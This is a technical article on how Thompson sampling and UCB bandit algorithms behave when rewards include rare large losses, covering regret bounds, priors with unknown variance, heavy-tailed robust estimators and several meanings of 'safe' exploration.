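# Thompson sampling when rewards include rare large losses, and what safety it guarantees

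## Bandits, Thompson sampling and four meanings of "safe"

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are uncertain. The chooser holds a probability distribution over hypotheses about the options, draws one hypothesis from it at random, and takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The chooser then uses the payoff to update the distribution. William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials, where doctors want to find the best treatment while also treating the trial's patients well. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), the method stayed obscure through the twentieth century and has since been used in online advertising and recommendation systems.

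Most of the theory assumes that rewards are rarely far from their average, but some options carry rare, large losses. A drug can help most patients but kill one in several thousand, and an investment can pay steadily for years and then collapse. The word "safe" has several meanings, and how well Thompson sampling handles such options depends on which one is meant.

### The bandit model and regret

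The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner faces K arms. Each arm i has a reward distribution with mean μ_i, both unknown to the learner. In every round, the learner pulls one arm and sees a reward from that arm only. The learner must choose between pulling the arm with the best average reward so far, for immediate reward, and trying a less-used arm that may turn out to be better.

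Write μ* for the largest mean. The gap of arm i is Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, the average amount that a pull of arm i gives up. If N_i(T) is the number of times the learner pulls arm i in T rounds, the regret is

R(T) = Σ_i Δ_i N_i(T).

Forty pulls of an arm with gap 0.5 add 20 to the regret, whatever rewards they produce. A learner that picks arms at random has regret that grows in proportion to T. Good algorithms reduce the expected regret to roughly log T.

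Bounds on expected regret can be frequentist or Bayesian. A frequentist bound holds for every fixed problem, meaning every fixed set of reward distributions. Bayesian regret is the expected regret averaged over problems drawn from a prior distribution, so a bound on it can hold even if the algorithm does badly on a few improbable problems. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) uses Markov's inequality to partly limit how often this happens. If the Bayesian regret is at most g, the prior probability of a problem whose expected regret exceeds M·g is at most 1/M. This gives little protection against rare disasters. If problems with a hidden catastrophic arm have prior probability one in a thousand, the bound still allows expected regret of 1,000·g on them.

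Russo and Van Roy show that a wrong prior also loosens the bound, multiplying it by at most the largest ratio of the true prior's density to the learner's. If the learner's prior gives probability zero to catastrophic arms and the true prior does not, that ratio is infinite, so the result gives no finite bound.

### Thompson sampling and UCB

In its bandit form the algorithm repeats three steps.

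1. For each arm, draw a value θ_i from the posterior distribution of that arm's mean.
2. Pull the arm with the largest θ_i.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior of the arm just pulled.

Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean reward for each arm, not a plausible individual reward. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) note in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that people often confuse the two. In their example, rewards are 0 or 1, and the learner has pulled two arms a thousand times each, for 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, for two successes. Thompson sampling pulls these arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, each equal to the posterior probability that the arm is the best. The second and third arms have the same observed success rate, but only the third is still uncertain enough to be worth trying.

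For Gaussian rewards with known variance σ² and a flat prior, the posterior has a simple form. After n_i pulls with average reward μ̂_i, the draw is

θ_i ~ N(μ̂_i, σ²/n_i).

The learner pulls every arm once at the start so that the formula is defined. (*Fast Online Learning with Gaussian Prior-Driven Hierarchical Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (2026) includes an algorithm with variance 1/(n_i + 1), which doesn't need these initial pulls.) If σ = 1 and one arm averages 1.0 after 100 pulls while another averages 0.6 after four, the second arm's draw is higher than the first's about 22% of the time. If the second arm still averages 0.6 after 100 pulls, this falls to about 0.2%.

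The spread of the draw depends on σ² and the number of pulls, not on the rewards. An extreme reward moves μ̂_i but does not widen the distribution, because the model takes σ² as given. A learner can include the variance in the posterior too, but the choice of prior then matters more. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) proves that Thompson sampling attains the best possible logarithmic growth in regret under a family of conservative priors, though this optimality does not extend to every prior.

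The usual alternative is UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a margin to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², the margin after n_i pulls is √(2σ² log(1/δ)/n_i), where δ is the chance of error the designer allows, usually set to shrink over the rounds. Arms with few pulls get wide margins, so the learner tries them. UCB needs no random draw, so the same data always lead to the same choice, except when arms tie. The two methods are still closely related. Russo and Van Roy prove that any sequence of valid confidence bounds yields a bound on the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling never computes confidence bounds.

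### Light tails, heavy tails, and which side they are on

Both methods rely on averages, and how far an average can mislead depends on the tails of the rewards. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, write the usual assumption as a pair of inequalities. A reward X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with variance factor v if, for every λ ≥ 0,

ln E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ vλ²/2 and ln E[exp(λ(μ − X))] ≤ vλ²/2.

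A reward X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with variance factor v if E[exp(λ(X − μ))] and E[exp(λ(μ − X))] are both at most exp(vλ²/2) for every λ ≥ 0. The first bound limits rewards far above the mean, and the second limits rewards far below it. Any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies both with v = 1/4. Sub-exponential rewards, such as the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, satisfy them only for λ up to some finite limit. The probability of extreme values falls exponentially, which is slower than for a Gaussian. Heavy-tailed rewards need only have a finite moment of order 1+ε, with ε between 0 and 1, so their variance may be infinite. For example, an insurance claim that exceeds x with probability x^(−3/2) for every x above 1 has mean 3 and infinite variance.

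Whether the heavy tail is on the side of gains or losses matters as much as how heavy it is. An insurer who collects a premium of 4 and pays that claim earns 1 on average, but can earn at most 3 and has no limit on what it can lose. A lottery ticket holder is in the opposite position. The learner may drop an arm with rare large gains too early, because it usually looks worse than it is until a gain arrives, but will keep pulling an arm with rare large losses, which looks better than it is.

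Rare large losses can occur even when the reward distribution has no heavy tail in the formal sense. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise, so its mean is −0.001. Its rewards are bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian, so a theorem for sub-Gaussian rewards covers it, provided that the algorithm uses the right constant. Hoeffding's lemma gives a variance proxy v of about 250,000, while the actual variance is about 1,000. A designer who sets σ² = 1 after seeing a few dozen rewards of 1 is running a misspecified algorithm, and the theorem no longer applies.

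### Four things "safe" can mean

Regret compares the arms' mean rewards, so it doesn't measure the learner's realized gains and losses. Suppose a steady arm gives a reward of 1 every round, while a risky arm gives 3 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01. The risky arm has the higher mean, 1.97. Over 1,000 rounds, always pulling the risky arm results in zero regret and an expected ten losses of 100, while always pulling the steady arm results in a regret of 970 and no losses.

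A patient or an investor would probably call an algorithm safe if it produced few large realised losses. By that standard, the steady learner is safe and the risky one is not. Ordinary regret bounds don't guarantee this kind of safety, because a learner that meets them must favour the arm with the highest mean, even if that arm sometimes produces large losses.

Researchers who study the regret tail want a low probability of large regret. Even when expected regret is small, an occasional run may go badly, typically because the learner settled on an inferior arm. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that for algorithms tuned to the best possible expected regret, including Thompson sampling, the probability of regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x. The regret tail describes regret over whole runs, so a light tail does not rule out large individual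 losses. The learner who always pulls the risky arm has zero regret in every run, the lightest possible tail, but still takes the ten losses.

Another approach changes the definition of the best arm. Tan, Prashanth L.A. and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of a traveller with an important meeting, who may prefer a slightly slower route if its travel time varies less. A risk measure such as mean-variance (which penalises variance) or CVaR (the average reward in a chosen worst fraction of outcomes) makes that preference precise. At the 5% level, the risky arm's CVaR is −17.6 and the steady arm's is 1, so the steady arm is best by this measure. But a learner with no prior knowledge of the arms has to pull the risky arm to find this out, and may lose 100 doing so.

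Finally, an algorithm can be safe in the sense that every action it takes meets a constraint. Russo and colleagues describe a simple form that allows, in each round, only actions whose expected reward is at least some floor. A floor of 1.5 admits the risky arm and excludes the steady one, the reverse of the CVaR ranking. A limit on expected cost can be just as permissive. If cost means the size of the loss, the risky arm has an expected cost of 1 per round, so a limit of 2 allows it. In Russo and colleagues' version, the learner computes the expected reward from what it has seen so far, so the rule keeps the true mean above the floor only if the model is right.

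Achieving low regret can also require violating a constraint. Fan and Glynn restate Lai and Robbins's 1985 theorem about algorithms whose pulls of inferior arms grow more slowly than any power of T on every problem in a class. Such an algorithm must, in expectation and for large T, pull each inferior arm at least about ln T / d times, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that arm's distribution to the best arm's (a measure of how easily data tell the two apart). For Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and a gap of 0.5, d is 0.125, so the minimum is about 8 ln T, or some 55 pulls at T = 1,000. If the constraint forbids that arm, an algorithm with excellent regret will keep violating the constraint as T grows.

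### What Thompson sampling guarantees on ordinary rewards

For rewards of 0 or 1 and a uniform prior, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove two frequentist bounds on expected regret. On a fixed problem it is at most

(1+ε) Σ_i Δ_i ln T / d(μ_i, μ*) + O(K/ε²),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms, ε is any small positive number, and d is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The leading term matches the Lai–Robbins limit up to the factor 1+ε. Over all problems it is O(√(KT ln T)), and no algorithm can do better than order √(KT). A simple extension of the algorithm carries the analysis over to any rewards between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, remove the logarithm for Bayesian regret: it is at most 14√(KT) for every prior over distributions on that interval, as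 long as the algorithm uses that same prior.

*Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the Gaussian draw given above for Gaussian rewards with known variance V. Unmodified posterior sampling has worst-case regret of order √(VKT log K), apart from regret from the initial pulls, and attains the exact Lai–Robbins constant as T grows. To remove the √(log K) factor, Jin and colleagues modify the algorithm so that, with probability 1 − 1/K, it uses an arm's average observed reward instead of a random draw.

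All of these guarantees concern means, and each depends on the scale of the rewards. Stretching the reward interval from length 1 to length 103, the distance from −100 to 3, multiplies Bubeck and Liu's bound by 103. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, the bound is then about 64,000. But the gap between the steady arm and the risky one is 0.97, so regret cannot exceed 970 even if the learner pulls the wrong arm every time. The bound drops below this trivial ceiling of 0.97T only after about 4.4 million rounds. Thompson sampling may do far better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

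## What a rare large loss does to the posterior

Because Gaussian Thompson sampling uses a fixed variance, it rates a bad arm as excellent until a rare large loss occurs, and it rates a good arm as terrible if such a loss occurs early.

### A loss that has not happened yet

The risky arm from the earlier example pays 1 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001, so its mean is −0.001. A safe arm pays 0.5 every round, and we assume the learner knows this to keep the arithmetic simple. The learner runs Gaussian Thompson sampling with a flat prior and an assumed variance of 1.

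After n pulls that all paid 1, the draw for the risky arm comes from N(1, 1/n). It exceeds 0.5 with probability Φ(0.5√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 0.69 after one pull, 0.94 after ten and 0.9999997 after a hundred. Over a long run without losses, the learner pulls the safe arm about twice on average.

The chance of 693 pulls without a loss is 0.999^693, or about one half. So in half of all sufficiently long runs, the learner pulls the worse arm at least 693 times before its first loss. After those 693 pulls, its regret is about 347, even though it has collected twice the reward the safe arm would have given.

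If the loss comes on the next pull, the risky arm's average drops to −0.44. The draw has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so in practice the learner never goes back. Avoiding the risky arm is the right decision, but 0.04 greatly understates the uncertainty, because the true standard error of that average is about 1.2. There is about a 13.5% chance that the learner has more than 2,001 clean pulls before the first loss. In that case, the average stays above 0.5 even after the loss, and the learner still prefers the risky arm.

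A better model changes this. Suppose the model fixes the two possible payoffs at 1 and −1,000 and puts a uniform prior on the probability p of a loss. The risky arm's mean is then 1 − 1001p, which exceeds 0.5 only if p is below 0.5/1001, or about 0.0005. Under the uniform prior, the probability of this is also about 0.0005, so Thompson sampling tries the risky arm with that probability in each round until the first pull. The chance that it tries the arm within 1,000 rounds is 39%. It takes almost 1,400 pulls without a loss before the posterior probability that the risky arm is better exceeds one half.

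The caution comes from the prior, not from posterior sampling. A uniform prior on p has a mean of 0.5, which implies an expected reward of −499.5 for the risky arm. Under a Beta(1, 999) prior, whose mean equals the true loss probability of 0.001, the learner tries the risky arm with probability 0.39 in the first round.

If the arm in fact always returned 1, caution would make the learner with the uniform prior wait about 2,000 rounds on average before trying it, giving up 0.5 in each round. The learner also could not have chosen this model by looking at its rewards, since a run of 1s contains no sign that −1,000 is possible.

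### An early loss on a good arm

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.999 and −50 with probability 0.001, so its mean reward is 0.949. A second arm has a mean reward of 0.5, which the learner knows. The learner pulls the first arm ten times and gets nine rewards of 1, then −50.

The average is now −4.1. With an assumed variance of 1, the draw comes from N(−4.1, 0.1), which has a standard deviation of 0.316. The rival's 0.5 is 14.5 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of a draw above it is about 3 × 10^−48. Thompson sampling never formally rules the arm out, but it won't try the arm again in any realistic number of rounds.

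In about 1% of runs, a loss arrives in the first ten pulls, and regret is then 0.449 per round. For any realistic T, this alone adds about 0.0045T to the expected regret, which therefore grows linearly. The logarithmic bounds don't apply because the assumed variance is wrong. A later loss does less harm. If −50 comes on the fiftieth pull, the average is −0.02 and the chance of a draw above 0.5 is about one in 8,500, so the learner will eventually return to the arm.

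A learner that treats the variance as unknown has a Student t posterior for the mean, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and takes its width from the observed spread of the rewards. Let S be the sum of the rewards' squared deviations from their average. Under a standard choice called the reference prior, the posterior after n pulls has n − 1 degrees of freedom and a scale of √(S/(n(n−1))). Here S is 2,340.9, which gives a scale of 5.1 with 9 degrees of freedom. The rival, at 0.5, is only 0.9 scale units above the centre, so the chance of a draw above it is about 0.2. The learner therefore tries the arm again after about five rounds on average.

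This recovery barely depends on how large the loss was, because under this model a huge loss is evidence of a huge variance as much as of a low mean. When every reward but one equals 1, the posterior's scale equals the distance between 1 and the average, so the rival at 0.5 is always less than one scale unit above the average. Replacing −50 with −1,000,000 lowers the chance of choosing the arm in the next round only from 0.20 to 0.17.

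That is useful if the arm is good and dangerous if it is not. After 693 rewards of 1 and a loss of 1,000 on the risky arm from the previous example, the learner with unknown variance still picks that arm with probability 0.26 in the next round. Before the loss, this learner is even more overconfident than the one with a fixed variance, because the rewards are all 1. S is therefore zero, the posterior has no width, and every draw for the risky arm is exactly 1.

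### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

The learner can recover from overrating a lucky bad arm because it keeps pulling that arm. For example, an arm that gives 0 with probability 0.999 and 50 with probability 0.001 has a mean of 0.05. If it gives 50 once in its first ten pulls, its average is then 5, and a learner that assumes variance 1 prefers it to the rival at 0.5. The zeros that follow bring the average down to 0.5 after 100 pulls in total, so the mistake lasts for roughly 90 pulls and adds about 40 to the regret. The unlucky good arm adds 0.449 in every round after the learner stops pulling it, because the learner no longer collects the rewards that would correct its average.

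Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) credits the term to Denrell and March (2001) and describes the same pattern in online reviews. Consumers who avoid badly reviewed products don't write the reviews that could correct an unfair rating, so bad ratings persist longer than good ones.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove a general version under two assumptions about how the algorithm chooses.

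- If it would pull an arm given that arm's record, it would also pull it given an equally long record with a higher average.
- When it doesn't pull an arm, that arm's past rewards have no influence on which other arm it pulls.

Then at any fixed time, the expected value of every arm's observed average is at most its true mean, and it is strictly lower whenever the number of pulls depends on the arm's own rewards. The theorem covers rare large losses because it only requires rewards to have a finite mean. For example, suppose two fair coins, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, are each tossed once, and the one that did better is tossed again, with ties going to the first coin. Each coin's expected average is 0.4375 rather than 0.5.

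Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling. Their extension may not cover a version that estimates the variance, since that version's choices depend on the spread of an arm's rewards as well as their average.

The theorem also assumes that the arm and the stopping time are fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the net bias can be positive when an analyst uses the data to choose when to stop and which arm to report. For example, someone who stops after the risky arm has had a long run without a loss, and reports it as the favoured arm, will report an average of 1 for an arm whose mean is −0.001.

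Bad luck on the best arm matters most for regret. Fan and Glynn prove that it is the typical cause of very large regret in a run.

### Probability matching and the size of a loss

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) notes that the algorithm is also called probability matching, because it chooses each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. An arm that is 10% likely to be best gets pulled 10% of the time, however bad it is if it isn't the best.

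Suppose the learner knows that one arm has mean 0.5. A second arm has mean 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise has a low mean. Let the low mean be 0.4 in a mild version and −1,000 in a severe one. Thompson sampling pulls the second arm with probability 0.1 in both versions. Its expected reward in the next round is lower than that of pulling the known arm by 0.004 in the mild version and about 90 in the severe one.

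UCB is no more sensitive to the size of the loss than Thompson sampling is. If the confidence level is strict enough to count a mean of 1 as plausible, UCB pulls the second arm immediately in both versions. It also has the same trouble with an early loss. With an assumed variance of 1 and an error probability δ of 1/t in round t, the good arm that averaged −4.1 after ten pulls has an index of −4.1 + √(2 ln t/10), which does not reach 0.5 until round 9 × 10^45.

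A designer who knows that rewards lie between −50 and 1 can use the variance factor for that range, about 650, and UCB then returns to the good arm at once. But this factor slows learning about everything else. If the learner also has to estimate the rival's mean, UCB needs about 89,000 pulls of the rival over a million rounds before its margin shrinks below the gap.

A planner that maximises expected total reward does take the size of the loss into account. Suppose for simplicity that one pull reveals the second arm's mean. In the severe version, trying the arm has an expected immediate loss of about 900 and an expected gain of 0.05 for each remaining round. The planner therefore tries it if more than about 18,000 rounds remain, and otherwise never does. In the mild version, two remaining rounds are enough. The planner is still not safe in the sense of avoiding losses, because with 20,000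 rounds left it will accept a 90% chance that the next pull has an expected reward of −1,000.

Exact planning is usually too hard to compute. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, derive a more tractable policy by minimising the sum, over all future rounds, of the squared expected regret in each round. When one arm is known, write θ for the difference between the unknown arm's mean and the known one's. The policy pulls the unknown arm with probability

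min(E[max(θ, 0)] / |E[θ]|, 1).

The numerator is the expected gain if the arm turns out to be better, and the denominator grows with the size of the possible loss. The formula gives a probability of pulling the arm of 1 in the mild version and 0.00006, or about one pull in 18,000 rounds, in the severe version.

Qu and colleagues also simulate both methods with two arms, rewards of 0 or 1 and uniform priors. After 20 rounds, an approximation of their policy had 30% lower regret than Thompson sampling. The simulation contained no large losses, so the improvement comes from more efficient exploration in general. Their policy still eventually tries the dangerous arm, but much later.

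Planning ahead doesn't always correct for early bad luck either. The Gittins index policy is optimal when later rewards count for progressively less. Qu and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Rothschild that this policy eventually settles on a single arm, and that with positive probability it is the wrong one. When distant rewards are worth little, giving up on an arm after a bad start can be optimal.

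### Which priors work when the variance is unknown

Estimating the variance brought the learner back to the good arm, but whether it leads to low regret in general depends on the prior. Honda and Takemura's *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* studies Gaussian rewards with unknown means and variances, using priors that are flat in the mean and proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α) in the variance. A smaller α puts more weight on large variances, so the posterior is wider and the learner returns more often to arms that look bad.

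The table gives their results and the probability of choosing the good arm after it has returned nine rewards of 1 and one loss of 50.

| Prior | α | Initial pulls per arm | Chance after the early loss | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in σ² | −1 | 5 | 0.23 | Best possible logarithmic growth |
| Uniform in σ | −1/2 | 4 | 0.21 | Best possible logarithmic growth |
| Reference | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | At least logarithmic, not optimal |
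| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 2 | 0.18 | At least a power of T |

The four priors hardly differ after that early loss, so it doesn't explain the gap in regret. They differ when the best arm's first few rewards happen to be low and close together. S is then tiny, and the posterior is narrow and centered too low.

In the proof, after n pulls of the best arm with S near zero, the chance of drawing a value above the rival shrinks in proportion to S^((n−1)/2+α), so the expected wait until the next pull grows as the reciprocal of that chance. For Gaussian rewards, the probability density of S near zero is proportional to S^((n−3)/2). Averaging the wait over this density therefore requires integrating S^(−1−α) near zero. The integral is finite if α is negative, diverges logarithmically if α is zero, and diverges as a power if α is positive. Because the wait can't exceed the horizon T, the two divergent cases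 give growth like log T and like a power of T, respectively. For the Jeffreys prior with two initial pulls, the power in the proof is √T.

Honda and Takemura prove the negative results for two arms where the learner knows everything about the inferior arm, which should make the problem easier. With the reference prior, the regret is at least a constant times log T, and that constant does not depend on the inferior arm's variance. The best achievable constant falls to zero as the variance does, so the reference prior is suboptimal at least when the variance is small.

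Honda and Takemura add that the high expected regret comes from very large regret in a small fraction of runs. They expect the same priors, which perform well in the other runs, to be good choices for someone who only wants low regret with high probability.

Even with the best prior, not knowing the variance increases the minimum number of times an inferior arm must be pulled. For an arm with gap Δ, that minimum is about log T divided by ½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²). If the variance were known, the divisor would be Δ²/(2σ²). Not knowing it raises the minimum by only 12% when the gap is half a standard deviation, but more than sevenfold when the gap is five standard deviations, because a very low average could also result from a very large variance.

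The failure of the Jeffreys prior is surprising because it works well in simpler models. Baudry, Suzuki and Honda (2023), in *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms*, list it as optimal for single-parameter exponential families, which include Gaussian rewards with known variance. The problems start when a model has a second parameter. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits* (2023) connects them to a known weakness of the Jeffreys prior in models with nuisance parameters. These are parameters the learner has to estimate but isn't interested in for their own sake, such as the variance of a Gaussian arm.

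The problem also occurs with non-Gaussian rewards. *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (2023) considers rewards spread evenly over an interval with unknown endpoints, and finds both the Jeffreys and reference priors suboptimal. A uniform prior is optimal there, but only under a particular parameterization. The paper suggests truncating the parameter space adaptively instead, which restores optimality without a search for the right prior in each model.

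None of these theorems covers the two examples above, because the rewards in those examples are not Gaussian. Gaussian rewards are never exactly equal, so they cannot produce a posterior with zero width, but an arm that usually gives a reward of exactly 1 produces one straight away.

### Variance-adaptive Thompson sampling

The simplest way to guard against an underestimated variance is to widen every draw. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives two variants of the Gaussian algorithm, one that inflates the variance of the draw and one that adds a bonus to the average. In the early-loss example, multiplying the variance by about 39 would raise the chance of choosing the good arm from 3 × 10^−48 to 1%. But the designer has to choose the factor, and inflating the variance slows learning on every arm.

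In *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain*, Saha and Kveton (2023) instead let the learner estimate a separate variance for each arm. Their algorithm, VarTS, uses an informative prior, unlike Honda and Takemura's. For each arm, it keeps a prior guess of the mean with a weight κ, and two numbers, a and b, that describe the precision (one over the variance). Each round has four steps.

1. Draw a precision λ for each arm from a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b.
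2. Draw a mean from a Gaussian centred on the posterior mean, with variance 1/(κλ).
3. Pull the arm with the largest drawn mean.
4. For the pulled arm, add 1 to κ and ½ to a, and increase b according to how far the rewards lie from their average and how far that average lies from the prior guess.

With a₀, b₀ and κ₀ as the prior values for each arm, the Bayesian regret is at most of order

√(T log T) · √(Σ_i b₀/(a₀ − 1) · log(1 + T/κ₀)).

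The ratio b₀/(a₀ − 1) is the expected reward variance under the prior, so the bound is smaller when the prior implies less noise. The theorem assumes that rewards are Gaussian and that the prior matches the distribution the problems are drawn from.

The theory is less settled for richer models such as generalised linear bandits, where the mean reward depends on an action's features through a fixed function. These models cover problems such as predicting clicks. *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (Perneczky, Abeille and Janz, 2026) proves a regret bound for them that adapts to the variance, and reports that two earlier attempts at such a proof were flawed. The new bound needs a warm-up phase, and whether the algorithm can do without one remains open.

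Saha and Kveton tested VarTS with ten arms over 2,000 rounds. When rewards were 0 or 1, it had about the same regret as Thompson sampling designed for such rewards. It outperformed that algorithm when rewards were spread between 0 and 1, with roughly a tenth of the variance. With Gaussian rewards, it came close to the best method, a UCB heuristic with no guarantee, and every other algorithm had at least 50% higher regret. They present the first two experiments as evidence that VarTS tolerates a wrong reward model. But rewards between 0 and 1 can't include a rare large loss, so the evidence doesn't extend to the arms considered here.

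Working through the two examples suggests that VarTS fixes only one of them. Both calculations use a₀ = b₀ = 0.5 and give the prior guess of the mean no weight, settings that Saha and Kveton use to reproduce an earlier algorithm. After nine rewards of 1 and a loss of 50, the learner chooses the good arm with probability 0.17, so it recovers quickly. After 100 rewards of 1 from the arm that can lose 1,000, its estimate of the reward variance is about 0.01, while the true variance is about 1,001. Saha and Kveton warn that underestimating the variance can cause linear regret, because the learner commits to an arm too early.

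A better prior delays this error without preventing it. With a₀ = 2 and b₀ = 1,001, the learner's expected variance starts out exactly right. It falls to about 20 after 100 clean pulls and to about 3 after 693, when there is still an even chance that no loss has occurred. A much larger a₀, with b₀ scaled up to match, would keep the estimate near 1,001 for longer, but only because the designer had already decided how much weight to give a clean record.

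## What heavy tails cost any bandit algorithm

Some of these errors come from a poor choice of prior, but heavy tails also cause problems that no prior or algorithm can avoid. Every learner, including Thompson sampling, needs more pulls to tell a good arm from a bad one and some outside knowledge of how large rare rewards can be.

### The moment assumption and robust averages

Bubeck and colleagues replace the sub-Gaussian condition with a bound on a single moment. Every arm's reward X must satisfy

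E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u

for some ε above 0 and at most 1, and some finite u. With ε = 1 this limits the variance, and a smaller ε allows heavier tails. The insurance claim with infinite variance described earlier qualifies for any ε below 0.5.

When the learner knows only a bound on the variance of the rewards, the ordinary average is too unreliable for UCB. UCB needs a margin of error that fails with a very small probability δ, such as 1/t² in round t. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the margin grows like √log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. With only a variance bound, the usual guarantee for the average makes it grow like √(1/δ). For δ = 1/t² and t = 1,000, these factors are 3.7 and 1,000.

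Bubeck and colleagues bring the logarithm back with three robust estimators.

- **Truncated mean:** this replaces a reward with zero if its size exceeds a threshold. For an arm's s-th reward the threshold is (us/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), so it rises as the learner collects more rewards.
- **Median of means:** this splits the rewards into about 8 log(1/δ) blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme reward can spoil only one block.
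- **Catoni's estimator:** this passes each reward's distance from the estimate through a function that grows only logarithmically, so an extreme reward has far less influence than it has on an average. It requires ε = 1.

Their algorithm, Robust UCB, is UCB with one of these estimates in place of the average. After n pulls its margin is proportional to (log t/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). With the truncated mean, the expected regret is at most

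Σ_i [8 (4u/Δ_i)^(1/ε) log T + 5Δ_i],

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. A second bound, which does not depend on the gaps, is of order u^(1/(1+ε)) (K log T)^(ε/(1+ε)) T^(1/(1+ε)).

The table leaves out constants and, in the second column, logarithmic factors.

| ε | Worst-case regret | Regret from an arm with gap Δ | Pulls needed to halve the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(1/2) | log T/Δ | 4 times as many |
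| 0.5 | T^(2/3) | log T/Δ² | 8 times as many |
| 0.1 | T^(10/11) | log T/Δ^10 | 2,048 times as many |

A finite variance is enough to achieve the same regret rates as with sub-Gaussian rewards. Logarithmic regret is possible even when the variance is infinite, but arms whose mean reward is close to the best arm's can then add a very large amount of regret.

Bubeck and colleagues also prove that these rates are nearly the best possible. For u = 1, every algorithm has regret of at least 0.01 K^(ε/(1+ε)) T^(1/(1+ε)) on some problem. If the number of times an algorithm pulls inferior arms grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class, its regret is at least 0.4 log T/Δ^(1/ε) on some two-armed problem with gap Δ, for large T. In the proof, both arms usually give a reward of 0 and occasionally a large one, and they differ only in how often the large reward occurs. With ε =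 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, for example, the large reward is 25, with probability 0.008 for one arm and 0.004 for the other. An algorithm can't compare the arms until it has seen enough of these rare rewards.

The same reasoning applies to losses. The risky arm in the earlier example loses 1,000 with probability 0.001, while the safe arm loses 0.5 per pull. Even if the algorithm is given the risky arm's two possible payoffs, it has to distinguish a loss probability of 0.001 from one just under 0.0005, at which the risky arm would be better. The Lai–Robbins bound then requires about 5,200 ln T pulls of the risky arm for large T. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 71,000 pulls, about 71 of which lose 1,000.

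Lee, Yang and colleagues show in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (2020) that Robust UCB incurs its extra logarithmic factor on some problems, so a better analysis cannot remove it. The exponent of T is the same in linear bandits, where an action's mean reward is a linear function of its features. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson prove in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) that the upper and lower regret bounds both grow like T^(1/(1+ε)), but their bounds differ in how they depend on the number of features.

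### Discarding losses makes a risky arm look better

Truncation gives up some accuracy about the mean in exchange for stability. With a threshold B, write 1{|X| > B} for a quantity that is 1 when the reward's size exceeds B and 0 otherwise. The true mean minus the expected truncated reward is then

μ − E[X·1{|X| ≤ B}] = E[X·1{|X| > B}].

When |X| exceeds B, |X|/B is above 1, so |X| is at most |X|·(|X|/B)^ε = |X|^(1+ε)/B^ε. Taking expectations shows that the size of the bias is at most u/B^ε.

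Discarding large gains makes an arm look worse than it is, and discarding large losses makes it look better than it is.

For the risky arm, u is about 1,001 when ε = 1. At any threshold B from 1 up to just below 1,000, the truncated rewards average 0.999 instead of −0.001, a bias of exactly 1. When B is just below 1,000, the general bound on this bias is 1.001, so it is almost tight here.

Suppose Robust UCB uses the correct u and pulls only this arm. Its threshold takes about 20,000 pulls to reach 1,000. By then the arm has produced about 20 losses, and Robust UCB has counted them all as zeros. The regret guarantee still holds because the margin allows for this bias. But for this arm the guarantee is about 64,000 ln T, which falls below the trivial ceiling of 0.501T only after about 1.8 million rounds.

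The median of means leads to the same error. A block of fewer than 693 pulls has a better than even chance of containing no loss, so the median of the block averages is usually exactly 1. With the prescribed number of blocks, each block reaches 693 pulls only after about 131,000 pulls in total.

On this problem, a wrong moment bound u makes a robust estimator far worse than an ordinary average. A designer who has seen only rewards of 1 might set u = 1. The truncated mean's threshold then stays below 1,000 for the first 35 million rounds, so the learner pulls the risky arm in all of them and counts about 35,000 losses of 1,000 as zeros. Gaussian Thompson sampling with an assumed variance of 1, which uses an ordinary average, usually drops this arm after its first loss.

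### Why the learner has to know something about the moments

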